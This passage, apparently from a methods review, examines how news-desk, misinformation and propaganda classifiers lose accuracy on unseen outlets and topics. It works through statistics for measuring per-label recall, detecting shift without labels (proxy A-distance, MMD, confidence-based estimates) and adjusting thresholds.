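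The counts allow a rough correction. At the unseen outlets, the classifier assigned to society 81% of society articles, 21% of economy articles, 10% of science articles and an average of 7% of the rest. In 1,000 articles with the original corpus's proportions, that gives:

| True desk | Articles | Labelled society |
|---|---|---|
| Society | 221 | 179 |
| Economy | 93 | 20 |
| Science and technology | 48 | 5 |
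| The other four desks | 638 | 45 |
| Total | 1,000 | 249 |

Precision is then 179/249, or 0.72, instead of 0.577. The exact figure depends on how the errors are divided among the other four desks, but it must be between about 0.70 and 0.74, because none of those desks had more than 29 articles classified as society. F1 for society rises to about 0.76, so the balanced design caused most of its apparent drop from 0.796.

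The same correction probably lowers precision for economy, which is rarer in the corpus than in the pool. If economy's false positives came evenly from the other desks, its precision would fall from 0.81 to about 0.72 and its recall would stay at 0.517, which makes economy the label with the real problem.

### Is economy a bad prediction or an editorial choice?

Sobhy argues that the economy result reflects editorial convention more than a weakness of the classifier. The main evidence is that the blinded annotator agreed with only 22 of the 40 economy labels (55%), close to the classifier's 51.7%. Most of the errors were also confusions with neighbouring desks, and three large language models did no better on economy.

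But the interval around that 55% runs from 40% to 69%, so the classifier could be anywhere from better than the annotator to 17 percentage points worse. Sobhy acknowledges that the sample is not enough to tell which is true.

A classifier could score higher than the annotator, because it can learn the habits of the outlets in its training data, whereas a person who has never studied an outlet has to guess where its editors would put a story. On the random split, F1 for economy was 0.82 at *Ouest-France* and 0.78 at *Le Monde*, but 0.44 at *Le Parisien* and *La Croix*. The low scores may rest on few articles, and F1 also depends on how common economy is at each outlet. Still, the differences suggest that outlets apply the label according to their own rules and not just the content of the texts.

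The training labels may also matter. When Sobhy trained only on labels taken from section names, economy recall on the unseen outlets was 0.583, or 175 articles out of 300 instead of 155. Sobhy treats the difference as noise, which it may be, but it makes it harder to claim that no further improvement is possible.

A better test would compare the annotator and the classifier article by article. If both miss the same economy stories, the text probably lacks the information needed to choose the label. If the annotator gets many of the classifier's errors right, the classifier has room to improve. The annotator could then read twenty or thirty labelled articles from each outlet and label new ones. A large improvement would mean the convention can be learned from examples.

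I think convention explains a good part of the result, though nobody can yet say how much. This makes little difference to someone counting economy articles, since the count will be too low either way. But it matters for choosing a remedy, because a local rule can be learned from labelled articles from the new outlet but not by training a larger model on the old outlets.

### A different weak label at familiar outlets

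Economy was the only desk with a recall below 0.8 at the new outlets. Science was almost as weak at familiar outlets, with a recall of 0.598. For the test on familiar outlets, Sobhy drew 100,000 further articles and scored the 63,245 whose web address gave a usable section.

Sobhy describes these as later articles, but they date from 2022 to 2025, and the training corpus runs mainly from 2018 to 2026. Because the two periods overlap, the passage of time cannot explain the low science score. Sobhy attributes it to the larger sample's noisier section names and smaller share of science articles.

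Of these two reasons, only the noise is convincing, because a lower share of science articles does not by itself reduce recall. Noisy section names could reduce it by attaching the science label to articles about something else. A different mix of science stories could also reduce it. The training labels may add to the confusion, since the language model supplied 2,215 of the 4,197 science labels and section names supplied the rest.

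The 82.1% accuracy on the larger sample probably overstates the classifier's overall accuracy, because it leaves out articles without a usable section. Those articles contain more society and economy news, which the classifier labels less accurately, and less sport and international news, which it labels more accurately.

Sobhy sorts the desks into tiers for researchers using the classifier. Sport, culture and international are safe for tracking volume, politics should be used with caution, and anything that isolates economy or society needs extra validation. Science meets the recall threshold for the safe tier only on the unseen-outlet pool. Its recall on the larger sample is 0.598, so it belongs with economy until someone has checked it on the outlets in question.

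### Satire inside a two-label classifier

A classifier can also fail on a fine-grained label that the results don't report separately. In misinfo-general, satire, questionable sources and conspiracy sites are all labelled "unreliable". Verhoeven and colleagues used a regression to estimate their classifier's accuracy for each type of publisher and political leaning. The table gives the median predicted accuracies.

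| Publisher type | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 86.2% | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| Questionable source | 46.1% | 46.1% | 30.9% |
| Conspiracy and pseudoscience | 32.5% | 79.4% | 31.2% |
| Satire | 7.1% | – | 14.1% |

The classifier was correct on 7.1% of left-leaning satire articles and called the other 93% or so reliable. This was on a random split, with other articles from the same publishers in the training data, so accuracy would probably be no higher on articles from new publishers.

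Satire makes up only about 0.6% of the articles, so the classifier's failure to detect it barely lowered overall accuracy. Training with two labels also didn't require the classifier to learn what satire is. It only had to learn what unreliable articles have in common, and satire shares little with articles from conspiracy sites.

Some of the apparent errors on questionable sources may come from the publisher-level labels. Verhoeven and colleagues read 157 articles, sampled across publisher types and leanings, and judged only 30 likely or almost certainly non-credible. Faulty labels are a less plausible explanation for errors on satire, since satirical sites invent their stories on purpose.

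The classifier's errors on reliable publishers were also uneven. It wrongly flagged about 21% of articles from right-leaning ones and 7% from centrist ones. A platform that used it to moderate news would wrongly flag articles from reliable right-leaning outlets about three times as often as those from reliable centrist ones.

### Types of news from unseen publishers

Giving each type its own label makes such failures visible. Rashkin and colleagues published an early example in 2017, a corpus with four labels: trusted news, satire, hoax and propaganda. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, 2020) reports that the corpus's articles came from eight sources, two of them propaganda, and that each article took its source's label. Holding out one propaganda source leaves only the other to represent that label in training, so a classifier cannot distinguish what is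 typical of propaganda from what is typical of that website.

Later work often reduced this corpus to two labels. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2022), in *Detecting Fake News by Enhanced Text Representation with Multi-EDU-Structure Awareness*, trained on satire from *The Onion* and on newswire articles, and tested with newswire from two sources absent from training. Their best model had an F1 of 0.96. It scored 0.89 on a second test set, which again includes *The Onion*, so the satire was not entirely new. Separating *The Onion* from newswire is much easier than separating propaganda from hoaxes, so these high scores don't show how well the model would make the harder distinction.

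Schlicht, Sezerer and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Commonsense Knowledge on Classifying False News and Determining Checkworthiness of Claims*, kept six types. They collected CIND, a set of 8,435 news articles that Reddit users had shared, and compared it with a sample of NELA 2019. Both use publisher-level labels. For the test on unseen publishers, they held out a tenth of each type's publishers and repeated this five times. On CIND they also trained on articles from before 2019 and tested on 2019, when many of the publishers were familiar. These are the F1 scores for BERT with title and text:

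| Type | CIND publishers | CIND, 2019 articles | CIND, unseen publishers | NELA publishers | NELA, unseen publishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satire | 42 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 8 | 0.14 |
| Neutral | 40 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 11 | 0.20 |
| Left-leaning | 36 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 23 | 0.38 |
| Right-leaning | 23 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 17 | 0.31 |
| Propaganda | 23 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 27 | 0.38 |
| Conspiracy | 16 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 16 | 0.50 |
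| Macro-F1 | | 0.71 | 0.44 | | 0.32 |

Propaganda lost 60 points, while satire lost almost none. Propaganda had looked like one of the most reliable labels on the 2019 articles. In articles from unseen publishers, BERT mostly mistook it for right-leaning news, which suggests that the model had learned to recognise particular propaganda outlets.

Satire scored well with 42 publishers and badly with 8. The NELA score of 0.14 is an average over five test sets, each with only one satirical publisher. Conspiracy scored fairly well in both corpora with only 16 publishers, so the number of publishers does not fully explain the results. Conspiracy sites may share enough subjects and vocabulary that a few represent the rest.

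CIND also helps interpret the satire result from misinfo-general. Satire has its own label in CIND and makes up 23% of the articles. In misinfo-general it has no label of its own and makes up a smaller share, and the classifier was mostly frozen. BERT's success on CIND shows that a model can recognise satire from the text, at least when it has many satirical publishers to learn from.

### Propaganda techniques at SemEval-2020

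Fine-grained scores can fall even when the outlets stay the same. In the competition that Da San Martino and colleagues organised, teams had to name the technique used in passages that annotators had marked as propaganda. The 371 training articles, 75 development articles for tuning and 90 test articles all came from the same group of outlets. Three further experts reviewed the test labels, but not the training or development labels.

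Blaschke, Korniyenko and Tureski (2020), in *CyberWallE at SemEval-2020 Task 11*, report their system's F1 for every technique. A selection:

| Technique | Share of development set | F1, development | F1, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | 30.6% | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Name calling | 17.2% | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Repetition | 13.6% | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Flag-waving | 8.2% | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | 6.4% | 0.53 | 0.28 |
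| Doubt | 6.2% | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Appeal to fear or prejudice | 4.4% | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Whataboutism, straw man, red herring | 2.7% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| All 14 techniques (accuracy) | 100% | 0.66 | 0.57 |

The score for loaded language, the most common technique, barely changed, which limited the drop in the overall score. Scores for repetition and exaggeration each fell by about 25 points.

One explanation is that the team had tuned its system too closely to the development set. Its special rule for repetition applied the label whenever the same text had already occurred in the article. But the three teams that led the final ranking also lost between 22 and 27 points on exaggeration. Since four different systems dropped by a similar amount, the cause probably lies at least partly in the test set. The extra review may have changed how the label was applied, which would be annotation shift, or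 the 90 articles may contain harder examples. All four teams could also have tuned too closely to the same 75 articles.

Scores for the rarest techniques are unreliable because they are based on so few examples. The organisers had merged "bandwagon" and "reductio ad hitlerum" into one label, which made up 0.5% of the development set, or about five passages. The winning team scored 0.80 on this label in the development set and 0.08 in the test set.

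### How many labelled articles each label needs

The **Wilson interval** gives a range for a true share, such as recall, when k out of n articles come out right. With p = k/n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

This confidence interval never goes above 100% and remains usable with small samples, unlike the simpler p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n). Here n is the number of test articles that truly have the label when calculating recall, and the number that the classifier gave the label when calculating precision.

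| Observed share | n = 40 | n = 100 | n = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35–65% | 40–60% | 44–56% |
| 80% | 65–90% | 71–87% | 75–84% |
| 95% | 83–99% | 89–98% | 92–97% |

Forty articles can show that a label is very unreliable, but little more. If a project needs a recall of at least 70%, an observed recall of 80% is just enough evidence with 100 articles, but not with 40. With 300 articles, the builder can start to compare desks that differ by ten points.

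Measuring the drop in a score between two corpora takes more articles than measuring the score in one, because both scores are uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 80% to 70%, the builder needs about 290 articles with the label in each corpus. Detecting a fall from 80% to 60% takes about 80 in each. F1 combines precision and recall and has no Wilson interval, so the usual way to estimate its uncertainty is to resample the test articles a thousand times and measure the spread of the scores.

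The formula also assumes that articles are independent, and articles from one outlet are not. If m articles come from each outlet and the correlation between their results is ρ, the sample is worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent articles. The 300 French economy articles came from four outlets, about 75 from each. Even a small correlation of 0.05 would reduce them to the equivalent of 64, and the interval for economy recall would widen from 46–57% to about 40–63%. Adding outlets therefore helps more than adding articles from the same ones.

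Measuring rare labels with a random sample requires many annotations. Science articles make up 4.8% of the corpus, so annotators would have to label about 2,100 articles to find 100 of them. Satirical articles make up 0.6%, so finding 100 would require labelling more than 15,000. Sampling by predicted label requires fewer annotations. Suppose a classifier marks 600 of 10,000 articles as economy. Annotators check 100 of the 600 and find 80 correct, so about 480 of the 600 are economy articles. They also check 400 of the other 9,400 and find 8 economy articles, or 2%, so the classifier missed about 188. Recall is then roughly 480/(480 + 188), or 72%.

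Precision is easy to measure this way, but recall remains uncertain. The interval for 8 out of 400 runs from 1.0% to 3.9%, so the number of missed articles could be between about 95 and 370, and recall between 57% and 83%. The builder can narrow these ranges by taking more of the sample from labels often given to economy stories, such as society and politics, and weighting the results by the size of each group.

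### When merging two labels is justified

Merging labels always removes some errors, and merging all of them gives a perfect score, so a higher score alone does not justify a merger. The builder should check how many of the weak label's errors would disappear.

The classifier missed 145 economy articles from the unseen French outlets, labelling 64 of them as society. Merging the economy and society desks would correct those 64 and give an F1 between 0.76 and 0.81, compared with 0.63 and 0.67 for the separate desks. The other 81 articles, more than half of the misses, would still be misclassified, including the 37 filed under politics.

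Rarity alone is a weaker reason to merge labels. Da San Martino and colleagues reduced their original 18 techniques to 14 by dropping one and merging five rare ones into two labels. Whataboutism, straw man and red herring became one label because all three divert attention from the argument. The two merged labels were still among the hardest, and no team's F1 on either exceeded 0.29 on the test set. Passages that serve the same purpose can share little wording, and merging their labels then adds examples without making the combined label much easier to learn.

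Merging two labels makes sense when most of the errors on one involve the other, human readers also confuse the two, and the project can do without the distinction. The economy label meets the second condition better than the first. If the project is about economic news, the builder can keep the label for finding examples, since about four in five economy predictions at the unseen outlets were correct. The builder can then label a sample by hand to estimate how much economic coverage there is.

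## Detecting a shift when the new corpus has no labels

Measuring recall for each label takes hundreds of labelled articles, and a classifier's developers often start with none from the new corpus. Statistical tests on unlabelled articles are fairly good at detecting whether the text has changed. Developers can also use unlabelled articles to estimate whether the classifier's accuracy has fallen, but any such estimate depends on an assumption that they cannot confirm from unlabelled text.

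### Changed text and lost accuracy

If the national daily redesigns its website and every article now ends with a subscription notice, a test that compares old and new articles will detect the change at once. But a classifier that ignores the notice will work as well as before.

Accuracy can also fall while the text stays the same. If a new editor at the coastal paper moves strikes from economy to society, the articles don't change, but the classifier's economy predictions for them become wrong. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a formal version of this, in which the inputs keep their distribution but each label has a probability β of being replaced at random by a different one. With β = 0.2, the accuracy of a classifier that was always right falls to 80%, and no test on the text alone could detect the drop.

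### A classifier that tells the corpora apart

One way to compare two corpora is to train a second classifier to guess which corpus an article came from. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) sets out the procedure:

1. Draw the same number of articles from each corpus, say 1,000.
2. Mark the training corpus 0 and the new corpus 1, and ignore the news labels.
3. Train a classifier on half of these articles to predict the mark.
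4. Measure its error e on the other half.
5. Calculate the proxy A-distance, 2(1 − 2e).

An error of 0.50 is no better than guessing and gives a distance of 0. An error of 0.10 gives 1.6, and perfect separation gives 2. With 1,000 test articles, guessing produces an error between 0.47 and 0.53 about 95% of the time. An error of 0.46 is therefore evidence of a difference, but a small one, since the distance is only 0.16. With enough articles, almost any two news corpora will show a statistically significant difference.

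The distance does not depend on whether the difference between the corpora matters for the labels. A single footer that appears in only one corpus can raise it to its maximum of 2. BERT identified the correct outlet for 80% of the AllSides articles, so a new outlet will usually be easy to tell from the old ones. The distance also stops being informative near its maximum, because if two new corpora both score 1.95, one may still differ from the training corpus much more than the other.

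It helps to delete outlet names and repeated lines before reading the words or articles that the second classifier relies on most. Words such as "ferry" and "harbour" suggest a change of subject, while "subscribe" suggests a change of template. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) found that such classifiers are useful for describing a shift and judging whether it is harmful. If the builder can label only thirty articles, it is sensible to choose them from those that the second classifier most confidently assigns to the new corpus.

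### Maximum mean discrepancy

**Maximum mean discrepancy** (MMD) needs no second classifier. An encoder turns each article into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. The similarity of two embeddings a and b is often calculated as

k(a, b) = exp(−|a − b|² / σ)

where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The squared MMD is then

average k within the old corpus + average k within the new corpus − 2 × average k between the corpora

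If the average similarity is 0.60 within one corpus, 0.70 within the other and 0.55 between them, the MMD is 0.20. It is about 0 if articles from different corpora are as similar as articles from the same one. To test whether 0.20 could be due to chance, the builder pools the articles, divides them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculates the MMD, repeating this a thousand times. The p-value is the share of random divisions with an MMD at least as large as the real one.

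MMD can only detect differences that show up in the embeddings. A sentence encoder trained to capture meaning may barely represent punctuation, which a fine-tuned classifier could be using as a shortcut. MMD can also miss a change in a small group of articles. A rise in strike stories from 1% to 4% of the corpus could matter a great deal for the economy label, but it moves the average embedding by only 3% of the distance between strike stories and the rest. The squared MMD is then less than a thousandth of what it would be between those two groups.

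### Tests on the classifier's own outputs

A third approach compares the news classifier's outputs on the two corpora. Rabanser and colleagues simulated many changes to the inputs and label proportions of image datasets. They detected these changes best by using a pretrained classifier to reduce each input to a few numbers, then running two-sample tests on those numbers.

The builder collects the probabilities of all seven desks for each article, then compares old and new articles one desk at a time. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 40% of old articles and 52% of new ones have an economy probability below 0.01, the gap at that value is 12 points. With 1,000 articles from each corpus, a gap above about 6 points is significant at the 5% level for one desk. Testing seven desks makes a false alarm more likely, so the limit should rise to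 about 7.5 points.

The old articles must be ones the classifier did not train on, because it usually gives more extreme probabilities to training articles. The test would detect that difference instead of a shift.

Comparing the classifier's outputs on the two corpora won't flag a new footer that doesn't affect them. But it also misses classification errors if the outputs resemble those from the old corpus. If the classifier confidently files stories about fish auctions under society, and they replace an equal number of real society stories, its outputs may look the same as before.

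### How well distance predicts lost accuracy

The evidence on detecting a shift without labels is mixed. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) trained classifiers to label Amazon product reviews as positive or negative, then tested them on clothing reviews after training on reviews of other products. The easier it was for a linear classifier to distinguish the training reviews from the clothing reviews, the higher the error on clothing.

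In a comparison of 12 English datasets for entity recognition, the task of marking names in a text, BERT models fine-tuned on one dataset also tended to lose more performance on datasets that were further from it. The relation was clearer for MMD on sentence embeddings (p = 0.002) than for word frequencies (p = 0.042), and clearest for differences in label counts (p < 0.0001). The label-count result arose partly because some datasets had entity types that others lacked, which is visible from the label lists alone. The 66 pairs reuse the same 12 datasets, so these p-values are probably too small, and the word-frequency result may be due to chance.

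Zhou and colleagues found that the best-classified unseen news sites were relatively close to training sites with the same reliability label. But calculating their distance ratio requires the new site's label, so the ratio can only explain a drop in performance afterwards, not predict one on an unlabelled corpus. They also trained a model to optimise these distances directly, but this did not produce a significant improvement.

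Suprem and Pu measured the overlap between datasets without using labels. For each pair of their nine fake-news datasets, they calculated the share of training texts whose nearest neighbour came from the other dataset rather than from the rest of the training set. Fully fine-tuned models were more accurate on datasets with more overlap. When they froze the model's embedding layer, the results scattered more widely.

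The clearest negative result for distance measures comes from image classification. In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) fitted regressions on artificially altered images, such as blurred ones, to predict lost accuracy from MMD, the proxy A-distance and similar measures. On images that other people had collected in other ways, these distances did not predict accuracy reliably, and the model's average confidence was a better estimate.

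To convert a distance into an expected drop in accuracy, a builder should therefore calibrate it on the kind of shift the classifier will face. With 13 outlets, the builder can hold out each in turn and record its distance from the other 12 and the classifier's accuracy on it. Thirteen points are too few for a precise prediction, but the builder can see whether the new outlet is further away than any tested so far.

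### The Ben-David bound

Ben-David and colleagues proved a limit on how badly a two-label classifier h can do on a new corpus. With p for the training corpus and q for the new one, and leaving out a term that shrinks as the samples grow, it is

err(h, q) ≤ err(h, p) + ½ d(p, q) + λ

A classifier's error on the new corpus is at most its error on the old one, plus half the distance between their texts, plus the lowest combined error that a single classifier can achieve on both.

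The distance d belongs to a family of classifiers, such as all linear ones. For any two members of the family, one can count how often they disagree in each corpus. The largest difference between these two rates, doubled, is d. It needs no labels. The third term is

λ = the smallest possible value of err(h′, p) + err(h′, q)

over every classifier h′ in the family. It is called the best joint error, and it is small only if a single classifier can do well on both corpora.

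Annotation shift increases λ. For example, two newspapers might print identical articles but file those about strikes, which make up 4% of the total, under different desks. The distance between the two corpora is then 0, but any single classifier's errors on them add up to at least 0.04, so λ is 0.04. A classifier that follows the first newspaper's rule perfectly has an error of 0 on that newspaper and 0.04 on the second. All of the second error comes from λ, which cannot be estimated from unlabelled text.

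Ben-David and colleagues say that estimating λ requires labels from the new corpus, and that anyone with enough labels would not need to adapt the old classifier. They left λ out of their experiments because they assumed that positive and negative words mean much the same in reviews of any product. A similar assumption is harder to defend for news desks. Sobhy's annotator agreed with the outlets on only 55% of economy articles, so λ could be large for that label.

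The bound is also too loose to be useful as a number. With an error of 0.05 on the old corpus and a proxy A-distance of 1.6, half the distance is 0.8, so the bound allows an error of 0.85 even if λ is zero. The proxy distance can also be smaller than d, so using it in the formula does not guarantee an upper limit on the error. The bound is more useful for explaining what can go wrong. It also motivates adversarial training, which tries to reduce the distance between the model's representations of the two corpora.

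### The same text with two possible accuracies

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that labelled old data and unlabelled new data are not enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on a new corpus. Determining it also requires an assumption about the shift that is strong enough to fix q(y|x), the probability of each label given the text.

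Suppose a classifier labels an article "economy" if it contains the word "euros". In the old corpus, 20% of articles contain the word, and 80% of those are economy articles, compared with 5% of the articles without it. In the new corpus, 40% of articles contain the word.

| Assumption | Accuracy | Economy precision | True share of economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 89% | 80% | 35% |
| Label shift | 88% | 93% | 47% |

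Covariate shift and label shift fit the unlabelled articles equally well. Under covariate shift, an article containing "euros" is as likely to be economy news as before. Under label shift, economy articles are as likely to contain the word as before, so its higher frequency means there are more of them. Choosing between these assumptions hardly affects overall accuracy here, but it changes the estimated share of economy news by 12 percentage points. Annotation shift would allow many other estimates.

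*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods for estimating performance without labels commonly assume covariate shift. One of them, importance weighting, reuses the classifier that distinguishes the two corpora. Each labelled old article gets the weight g/(1 − g), where g is that classifier's estimate of the probability that the article comes from the new corpus, assuming equal samples from each corpus. An old article about a port with g = 0.8 gets a weight of 4, and a stock-market report with g = 0.2 gets a weight of 0.25. The weighted share of old articles that the news classifier labels correctly is an estimate of its accuracy on the new corpus. If the corpora barely overlap, a few old articles have nearly all the weight and the estimate is unreliable.

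### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Two simpler methods use the classifier's confidence, meaning the highest probability it gives to any label. Guillory and colleagues proposed the **difference of confidences** (DoC). It estimates accuracy on the new corpus as

accuracy on old articles − (average confidence on old articles − average confidence on new articles)

Garg and colleagues proposed **average thresholded confidence** (ATC). The builder finds the threshold t at which the share of old articles with confidence above t equals the classifier's accuracy on those articles. The share of new articles with confidence above t is then the estimate of the classifier's accuracy on the new corpus. As with the output tests, the old articles must be labelled and must not have been used for training.

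Here are invented confidences for ten articles from each corpus, in percent, where the classifier labelled eight of the ten old articles correctly.

| Corpus | Confidences | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 99, 98, 97, 95, 93, 90, 85, 80, 65, 50 | 85.2 |
| New | 98, 96, 92, 88, 81, 75, 68, 62, 55, 45 | 76.0 |

Average confidence fell by 9.2 points from the old articles to the new ones, so difference of confidences (DoC) subtracts 9.2 from the old accuracy of 80% and estimates about 71%. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) uses a threshold of 70%, because eight of the ten old articles have confidence above it, which matches the 80% accuracy. Six of the ten new articles are above the threshold, so ATC estimates 60%. Using the new articles' average confidence directly as the estimate would give 76%.

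These estimates differ because the methods make different assumptions. Average confidence assumes that the classifier is well calibrated on the new corpus. DoC allows it to be overconfident, but only by the same amount as on the old corpus. ATC allows other kinds of miscalibration, as long as the share of articles scoring above the threshold set on the old corpus still matches the classifier's accuracy.

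### Results on text

Garg and colleagues tested these methods with DistilBERT on two text datasets. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, after they rescaled the model's probabilities using old data.

| Method | Amazon reviews | Online comments |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| Difference of confidences | 2.3 | 11.0 |
| Disagreement between two models | 17.9 | 16.7 |
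| Average thresholded confidence | 1.6 | 7.1 |

The third method trains the same model twice with different random settings and estimates the error as the share of articles on which the two copies disagree. It did badly on both datasets, possibly because copies of one pretrained model tend to make the same mistakes. ATC was best on both, but an estimation error of 7 points is larger than the entire drop in accuracy that Sobhy measured on unseen French outlets.

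ATC also did worse on images when a label covered kinds of object that were absent from training. Across four datasets, its average error with entropy as the confidence score was 4 to 10 points for familiar kinds of object and 7 to 18 points for new kinds. The same problem could arise in news when the economy label starts to include stories on a subject absent from training, such as fish auctions.

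*Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) found that a fine-tuned encoder's confidence separated correct outputs from wrong ones much less well on unfamiliar text. ROC-AUC was 0.922 on familiar text, 0.633 on news and 0.615 on tweets, where 0.5 is guessing. A generative model's confidence in the words it had marked was a weaker signal than the encoder's on familiar text (0.801) but a better one on news (0.690) and tweets (0.721). The generative model was also asked several times, and how often it repeated an answer was a fairly well calibrated measure of confidence, except at the top of the scale. On both news and tweets, its most consistent answers were less accurate than somewhat less consistent ones.

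Training a model to predict its own accuracy does not clearly solve this. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) tested ten language models trained this way. On questions similar to a training question, their stated confidence followed their true accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, it followed how often they gave the same answer, whether or not that answer was right.

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that existing methods are limited because they rely only on evidence from the model under evaluation. It adds a second, general-purpose model to check the first. This should help when the two models make different mistakes. But if both label articles about strikes as economy and the new outlet doesn't, their agreement will wrongly suggest that the label is correct.

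### When a classifier is confidently wrong

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, show that confidence can fail badly. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to distinguish human-written from machine-written text in nine of the ten domains of the MAGE corpus, then tested it on the tenth. They repeated this with each domain held out in turn and pooled the results, which covered 5,000 human-written and 5,000 machine-written texts.

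The detector gave 99.4% of the texts a probability of at most 0.05 or at least 0.95. Only 69% of these near-certain classifications were correct. It classified 3,019 of the 5,000 human texts (60.4%) as machine-written with near certainty.

These figures imply that average confidence was at least 94.7%, about 25 points above the true accuracy. DoC would probably have done little better. On MAGE's standard split, with familiar domains, the same kind of detector had an average recall of 89.2%. Confidence cannot exceed 100%, so average confidence can have fallen by at most 5.3 points, and DoC would have estimated an accuracy of at least 84%. ATC's result is harder to guess because its threshold would probably be above 0.95, where tiny differences in probability determine the estimate.

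In nearly all the near-certain errors, the detector labelled human text as machine-written. It therefore recognised machine text almost perfectly but missed most human text. Even a correct estimate of overall accuracy would not have shown this.

A test on predicted labels would have shown a change. The detector must have labelled about 80% of the texts machine-written, when the true share was 50%. But without labels, a builder could not tell whether the detector was wrong or the corpus really contained more machine-written text. Someone who assumed label shift would have wrongly concluded the latter and trusted the detector.

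The detector still ranked texts quite well, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.934 across domains, so much of the problem was the threshold it used to separate the two labels. Its lowest ROC-AUC was 0.825, on XSum, the BBC news domain.

### Estimates for a single label

The builder can apply ATC to one label at a time. To estimate precision for the economy label, the builder takes only the old articles that the classifier labelled economy and sets the threshold so that the share of them above it equals the old precision. If 390 of 600 new economy predictions are above that threshold, the estimated precision is 65%.

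*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) found that fitting the estimate separately for each class can help with rare classes. In a test on heart images from only the two rarest classes, this cut DoC's average error from 14.4 to 5.1 points but barely changed ATC's, which went from 3.2 to 3.1. The images were artificially altered, so the errors may be larger when the news outlet changes.

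Recall is harder to estimate because it depends on articles that the classifier gave other labels. Suppose the economy probabilities add up to 480 over the 600 articles labelled economy, and average 0.02 over the other 9,400. That implies 188 missed articles and a recall of 72%. If the average should have been 0.04, recall is 56%. The estimate depends on the accuracy of very small probabilities, which an overconfident classifier often puts too close to zero.

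### Articles that belong to no known label

Open-set classification adds an "unknown" answer for articles that fit none of the existing labels. Costache and colleagues describe the simplest method, which is to answer "unknown" whenever the classifier's confidence is below a threshold. They point out that the threshold is hard to set because nobody knows in advance how many new articles fall outside the existing labels.

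Suppose a detector flags 80% of the articles with an unknown label and 5% of the others. In a corpus of 10,000 articles where 1% have an unknown label, it flags 80 of these and 495 others, so 14% of the flagged articles have an unknown label. If 20% of the corpus has an unknown label, it flags 1,600 of these and 400 others, so the share rises to 80%.

A classifier's confidence is a poor guide to shift when it is nearly always high, so some methods look for outliers in the embeddings. The local outlier factor compares how densely articles are packed around a given article with how densely they are packed around its nearest neighbours. An article in a much sparser area than its neighbours is a possible outlier.

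A new outlet can also mislead outlier methods. Costache and colleagues distinguish semantic shift, where new labels appear, from background shift, such as a change in formality. A detector that reacts to background shift will reject sport and politics articles just because the new outlet writes differently. The two shifts are difficult to separate without examples of unknown labels. Outlier methods can also miss articles that belong to new labels. Sobhy left environment and health out of the French label set, and many articles about hospitals or pollution probably read too much like ordinary society news for any outlier method to flag them.

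Suprem and Pu built a reject option that also uses the training labels. It groups the training embeddings into small labelled clusters and rejects a new text if the classifier's answer differs from the label of the nearest cluster. They also suggest treating a distance of more than one standard deviation from the cluster's centre as a reason to reject. For a model trained on one dataset, F1 rose from 0.79 to 0.94 on one unseen dataset but fell from 0.58 to 0.55 on another. Rejecting difficult texts can by itself raise a score, so the builder should also report the share rejected for each label.

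A builder can test any of these methods before using it by leaving one desk out of training and checking how many of that desk's articles the method flags. Adding articles from familiar desks at an unseen outlet shows how many ordinary articles the method flags because of style. Repeating the test for each desk gives a range of results, and desks closely related to those still in training will probably be the hardest to detect.

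Once the method has flagged articles in the new corpus, the builder can group them by subject and read a few dozen from the largest groups. If the articles in a group do share a subject, the group may need its own label, but the label has to fit the existing set. Costache and colleagues give the example of a list with sports, politics and economics, where "culture" would fit and "breaking news" would not, since breaking news can be about any of those subjects.

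## Adjusting probabilities, thresholds and counts to the new corpus

The builder can recover some of the accuracy lost on a new corpus without retraining the classifier, by reweighting its probabilities, moving its thresholds or correcting the total for each label. Most of these repairs assume that the classifier still treats each kind of article as it did before, so the first step is to check this.

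### Two error rates behind a fall in F1

When ISOT's topics changed, the F1 of Verma's best linear classifier fell from 0.9905 to 0.8067, and the share of fake articles fell from 46.1% to 11.9%. On the new topics, recall was 0.950 and precision 0.701. Among 1,000 such articles, 119 are fake, and the classifier finds 113 of them. At that precision, it flags 161 articles in all, so 48 of the 881 real articles, about 5.5%, are false positives.

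At the old share of fake articles and the same two rates, the classifier would find 438 of 461 fake articles and flag about 29 of 539 real ones. F1 would be about 0.94, close to the 0.943 Verma obtained by resampling.

Verma attributes most of the fall to the new label share and a badly placed threshold. But the new share would have done little damage by itself. On the random split, recall was 0.988 and the classifier flagged only 24 of 4,186 real articles, or 0.57%. Combining each pair of rates with each share gives these F1 scores:

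| Error rates | 46.1% fake | 11.9% fake |
|---|---|---|
| From the random split | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| From the new topics | 0.94 | 0.81 |

The false-positive rate rose almost tenfold, and false positives lower precision most when fake articles are rare. Verma's date split, with 11.3% fake articles and an F1 of 0.977, is consistent with this explanation.

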